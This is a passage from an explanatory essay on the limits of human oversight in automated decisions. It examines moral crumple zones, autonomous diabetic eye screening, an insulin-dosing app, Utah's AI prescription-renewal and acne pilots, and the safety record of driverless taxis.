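Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human in an automated system can absorb blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The public and the courts hold the nearest operator responsible for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

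One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. They made serious errors, but years of flying with automation had given them little practice in flying an airliner manually at high altitude, and they had to take over without warning when the instruments were least reliable.

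A fatal accident in Arizona in 2018 shows how the law can divide the blame. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent their complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

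Doctors who approve AI drafts could end up in the same position. A developer chooses how the draft looks, and a hospital decides how many drafts a doctor must approve in an hour. If she misses the one dangerous error in a thousand, she is still the one who signed the order. A jury sees only the case that went wrong, even though the earlier experiments suggest that many competent colleagues would have missed the error too.

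Green (2022) took the objection further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. The policies may make matters worse, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Green would require an agency to show that using the algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports its proposed form of oversight. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

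Green wrote about government algorithms that may influence decisions about bail or welfare benefits, and some medical software already has to undergo more testing. But his objection applies directly to decision support that the FDA doesn't regulate because a doctor could review it. Nobody has to show that doctors do review it, or that their review makes patients safer.

The best reply is that a named person gives the patient recourse. A patient who disagrees with a decision can ask the doctor to explain or reconsider it. If she is harmed, she can complain to the licensing board or sue, and the doctor's insurance can pay. Someone who follows a general chatbot's advice may have only its terms of service and a company that says the product was never meant for medical use. Recourse matters even if the doctor catches few errors, because it applies after a mistake. The argument is weaker if the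 doctor has no real power to change the decision, as when an insurer's reviewer has 1.2 seconds for each claim.

A patient could still have a named doctor to turn to even if the hospital and the developer paid for failures that the doctor could not reasonably have prevented. To distinguish such failures from ordinary carelessness, a court would need to know how doctors perform under the same conditions. If a hospital had found that its doctors catch 80% of planted errors when reviewing 20 drafts an hour and 30% when reviewing 60, and then required 60, the test results would be strong evidence against it.

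## Where does AI already decide without an expert, and on what conditions?

A patient has a named doctor to turn to only if a doctor makes or approves the decision. A few medical AI systems already work without a doctor's approval, and others are moving towards doing so in stages. Some answer a single question about the eye, while one in Utah chooses a patient's first acne prescription.

### An eye test with two answers

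In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore. The software checks for diabetic retinopathy in a family doctor's office, and no eye specialist has to interpret the result. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, but many people with diabetes skip their regular eye examinations.

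An assistant with a few hours' training takes two photographs of each eye with a specified camera. The software checks their quality and prompts the assistant to retake them if necessary. It then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that she does not and should repeat the test in 12 months. If the assistant can't get usable photographs, the patient also goes to a specialist. The FDA limited the test to adults who had no diagnosis of retinopathy, and excluded people with warning signs such as persistent loss of vision.

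Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the pivotal trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Complete results were available for 819 people.

| | More than mild retinopathy | No more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| AI said to see a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| AI said to return in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

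The AI found 87.4% of the people with the disease and cleared 89.5% of those without it. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% before the trial.

A specialist examines everyone with a positive result before treating them, so each of the 65 false alarms leads only to an extra appointment. The decision to wait a year is the only one nobody checks. It was wrong for 25 of the 581 people who received it (4.3%), but retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so the next test would often catch the disease in time.

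A referral protects patients only if they see the specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to the AI test during a clinic visit or to an ordinary referral for an eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. But of the 25 with an abnormal AI result, only 16 then saw an eye specialist.

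The maker carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's errors. The American Medical Association has asked the same of all developers of autonomous clinical AI since 2019.

### Insulin doses within a doctor's plan

People with type 2 diabetes who start long-acting insulin usually begin with a low dose and raise it over several weeks. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, while too much can make it dangerously low. The FDA (2025) cleared an app called UpDoc for this task on 23 December 2025. According to the FDA's review summary, patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and missed doses by voice or text, and the app replies with instructions. It can also take readings directly from a glucose meter.

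UpDoc carries out a treatment plan that a clinician has specified, as the law firm McGuireWoods explains. A plan might set a blood glucose target of 5 to 7 millimoles per litre before breakfast, add two units of insulin after three high morning readings, reduce the dose after any reading below 4, and never exceed 40 units. If a patient on 20 units reports 9.0, 8.5 and 9.2, the app tells her to take 22. Nobody authorises that increase, so UpDoc is past the boundary between A2 and A3 on the clinical gradient, but a clinician chose the rule for this patient.

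According to another law firm, Steptoe, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. This prevents the model from inventing a dose, but if it records 17 when the patient said 7, the algorithm will apply the plan to the wrong reading. A direct connection to the meter removes that risk.

There is less public evidence for UpDoc than for the eye test. The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, a route that doesn't always require a new clinical trial. UpDoc's founders had earlier helped run the 32-patient insulin trial described in a previous section, which used a voice assistant on a smart speaker. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had reached their blood sugar target, compared with 4 of the 16 without it. That is a large benefit, but a group of 16 is far too small to measure the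 rate of rare, severe falls in blood sugar. Even if none of the 16 had one, the true rate could be as high as 17%.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah created an office in 2024 that can suspend state rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. In January 2026 it launched a pilot with Doctronic, a New York company whose AI renews prescriptions. The parties had signed the contract in October 2025. It appears as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and describes how a renewal works:

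1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records.
3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about her other drugs, recent changes in her health and whether she has had the recommended blood tests.
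4. If the case fits clinical guidelines, the AI approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a dose.
5. It refers the case to a physician if the facts conflict, the case is complex, or the records show a newer prescription with a different dose. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

The list of drugs has 192 entries, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford. It includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

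Physician supervision is meant to decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI crosses the delegation boundary by sending each renewal before a physician reviews it. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The first 250 patients average only 1.3 per drug on the list, and since a few drugs account for most prescriptions, many may not come up at all before the AI starts to act alone. By the 3/*n* rule, even if none of 1,250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate could still be 0.24%. At that rate, there would be 48 cases of serious harm among 20,000 patients, and Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year.

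Monthly sampling finds rare errors slowly. If the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes one dangerous mistake a month, a 5% sample will include such a mistake about once every 20 months. By the time a reviewer sees it, the patient will probably have taken the drug.

### What the reviewing doctors agreed with

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and passed 280 to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the rest. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

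A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases. That figure could not be lower than 91%, because the second physician did not review renewals the first had accepted. Without any review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal that one physician wanted to hold back, including about 22 that neither physician would have approved yet. Most of these patients probably needed the drug anyway. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

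A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. The patient with a potassium level of 5.8, for example, wants more lisinopril, which is on Doctronic's list. Surescripts shows which drugs she has collected, but not her test results. If the AI asks whether she has had her blood test, she can truthfully say yes. The AI would then recommend the renewal and the reviewing physician might well agree, because neither has seen the result. Their agreement shows whether the AI reasons like a doctor with the same information, but it is weak evidence that the information was sufficient.

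The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recognises this weakness and concedes that past test results matter most in long-term treatment. It argues that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the list includes metformin, for which the memorandum itself says a recent kidney test is relevant. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline both. It rejected a strict requirement because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

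After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between AI and physicians as minor to moderate risk at most. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Outside security testing found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely.

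The system was not yet autonomous as of October 2026, although press reports often call it that. A physician still approved every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026, in Hungarian).

### The dispute over the pilot

Utah's main reason for the pilot is that people who can't get a prescription renewed may stop taking their drugs. The memorandum cites estimates that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. It also points out that busy clinics often approve renewals in batches with little review, and that a Utah pharmacist may already give a patient an emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber.

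The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that each refill requires a new assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. Officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason answers the board's objection to the first phase but not to the later phases. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe and effective.

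Gerke, Parikh and Cohen asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 whether Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot addresses a clinically meaningful problem (quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*). Patients also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness, and faster renewal fixes none of these. Gerke told the University of Illinois News Bureau that a state's waiver does not automatically make unproven medical technology legal under federal law. The three accept that autonomous renewal may bring benefits "in narrowly defined clinical contexts", according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*.

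Federal regulation of AI that renews prescriptions for patients may stay unsettled for some time. Such an AI can't use the FDA's exemption for software that advises professionals, but *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

Doctronic's founders defend the pilot mainly by arguing that it improves access and is cautious. Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of missed medication comes from friction in getting a prescription, and that the AI can remove at least one cause. He called the list of drugs very conservative and said the AI checks for interactions at every renewal. By his figure, the service would leave about 70% of the problem untouched, and he counts patients who can't afford their drugs in the other 30%. Still, a cheap service could be justified even if it solves only a modest share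 of a very large problem, provided the state can show that its users take their drugs more regularly.

His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can tune the system to approve more requests that it now refers. That would help patients the AI refers unnecessarily, but the AI could also approve more renewals that a physician would have stopped. The 91% agreement figure would not apply to the tuned system, so the physicians would need to check it again. The contract lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but sets no minimum score for moving to the next. Mello, quoted by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted product without the scrutiny the original received.

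Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear at first. Under the contract, the state won't discipline Doctronic or the physicians named on the prescriptions for letting the AI approve renewals, but injured patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic's terms of service still said the company could not be held liable for malpractice, and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The State of Utah later showed the board slides listing improvements, including revised liability terms, an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug.

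### Acne cream, pelvic floor exercises and heart failure

Utah has since approved more pilots. Since April 2026, Legion Health has tested a chatbot that renews prescriptions for 15 lower-risk psychiatric drugs, according to Social Mag's *L'Utah autorise les prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three others, which the state announced on 5 October. August AI renews long-term prescriptions for stable adults. Expect Fitness drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its app can write a first prescription for mild or moderate acne.

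Patients photograph their faces from five angles, and Nolla's app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. For the first 100 patients, two physicians review each prescription before it goes out. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), the app then prescribes by itself for 400 patients, with weekly reviews afterwards. After that phase, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The licensing board met with the company before approval and chose a physician to oversee the reviews.

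Unlike Doctronic's contract, Nolla's has a pass mark. The app must agree with the physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient can't have the drug. This is an improvement, although 100 patients may include few hard stops. If there were ten and the app caught them all, its true miss rate for hard stops could still be as high as 26%. The stakes are lower than with heart drugs because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

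All three October pilots start with a licensed professional reviewing the AI's work before it takes effect. Utah has also signed agreements with its two largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools, with outside evaluators involved in oversight. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an Intermountain executive explained the interest in these tools by saying he expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035.

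The most ambitious American project is ADVOCATE, a programme launched by the federal Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) to build AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease, including heart failure. It is still in development and not yet a service for patients. Managing heart failure is much harder than renewing a prescription, because patients often need four kinds of drug and a clinician raises each dose in steps while watching blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. An agent that did this alone would be at A4. The potential benefit is also larger, since so few patients now receive the recommended combination. ARPA-H also wants a second AI to supervise the agents.

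### How taxis lost their drivers

Mistakes in driving can kill, as they can in medicine, but some taxis now run without a human driver. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, tested its cars for years with a person behind the wheel before opening a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips in four US cities with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo researchers did the study, but federal rules require the company to report crashes, so outsiders can check much of the data. The cars had not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/*n* rule a company would need about 300 million miles without a death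 to show that its cars do better.

When a Waymo car can't continue safely, it tries to stop in a safe place, and remote staff can send it guidance. Stopping is usually safe, but not always. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and its owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi service the following year. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. A fallback that works for one car may fail when hundreds need it at once. A clinic would have a similar problem if its AI suddenly referred every patient to the same two doctors.

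Medicine lacks several of the conditions that made this evidence possible. A serious crash is obvious within seconds and usually leaves a damaged car and a police report. If the lisinopril patient develops an irregular heartbeat three weeks after a renewal, the hospital may not know that an AI approved the renewal, and the problem might have occurred anyway. Researchers can also compare crashes per million miles with a fairly good figure for human drivers, but nobody keeps a similar count of harm from renewals that doctors approve.

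Most prescriptions can wait an hour for a doctor, whereas a self-driving car must brake before a remote human could help. Clinics can therefore test an AI on thousands of real decisions while a physician still approves each one, as Utah is doing in its first phase.

### Conditions that recur

Five conditions come up repeatedly in these cases, although none of the medical systems meets all of them equally well.

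| | Eye test | UpDoc | Doctronic | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One disease, two answers | Insulin doses under one patient's plan | Renewals, but of 192 drugs | Driving in selected areas |
| Known inputs | Photographs from a specified camera | Blood sugar readings, spoken, typed or sent by a meter | Patient's answers and pharmacy records, often without test results | The car's own sensors |
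| Safe fallback | An eye specialist | The clinician who set the plan | A physician | A safe stop and remote staff |
| Measured outcomes | Accuracy against expert graders | Blood sugar, in a small trial of a forerunner | Agreement with physicians so far | Crashes per million miles |
| Liable party | The maker, with insurance | No public test of how maker and clinician would share liability | The company, under revised terms | The company |

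The conditions depend on one another. A narrow task makes it possible to list the inputs a decision needs, and an AI can hand over a case safely only if it has the input that reveals the danger. Doctronic's fallback is sound in itself, but it can't help a patient with abnormal potassium if the system has no potassium reading. Liability matters partly because a company that pays for the harm it causes has a reason to measure that harm.

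A clinic that wanted to let an AI renew lisinopril without a doctor could apply all five conditions. It could limit the AI to renewing this drug at an unchanged dose, using potassium and kidney results read directly from the laboratory. If any result was missing, old or abnormal, the request would go to a doctor, who must respond the same day because a patient who waits may run out of tablets. The clinic would repeat the blood tests on schedule and compare the results, and any hospital admissions, with those of patients whose doctors renewed the drug. Before the first renewal, the clinic and the developer would agree in writing on who pays if the system harms someone.
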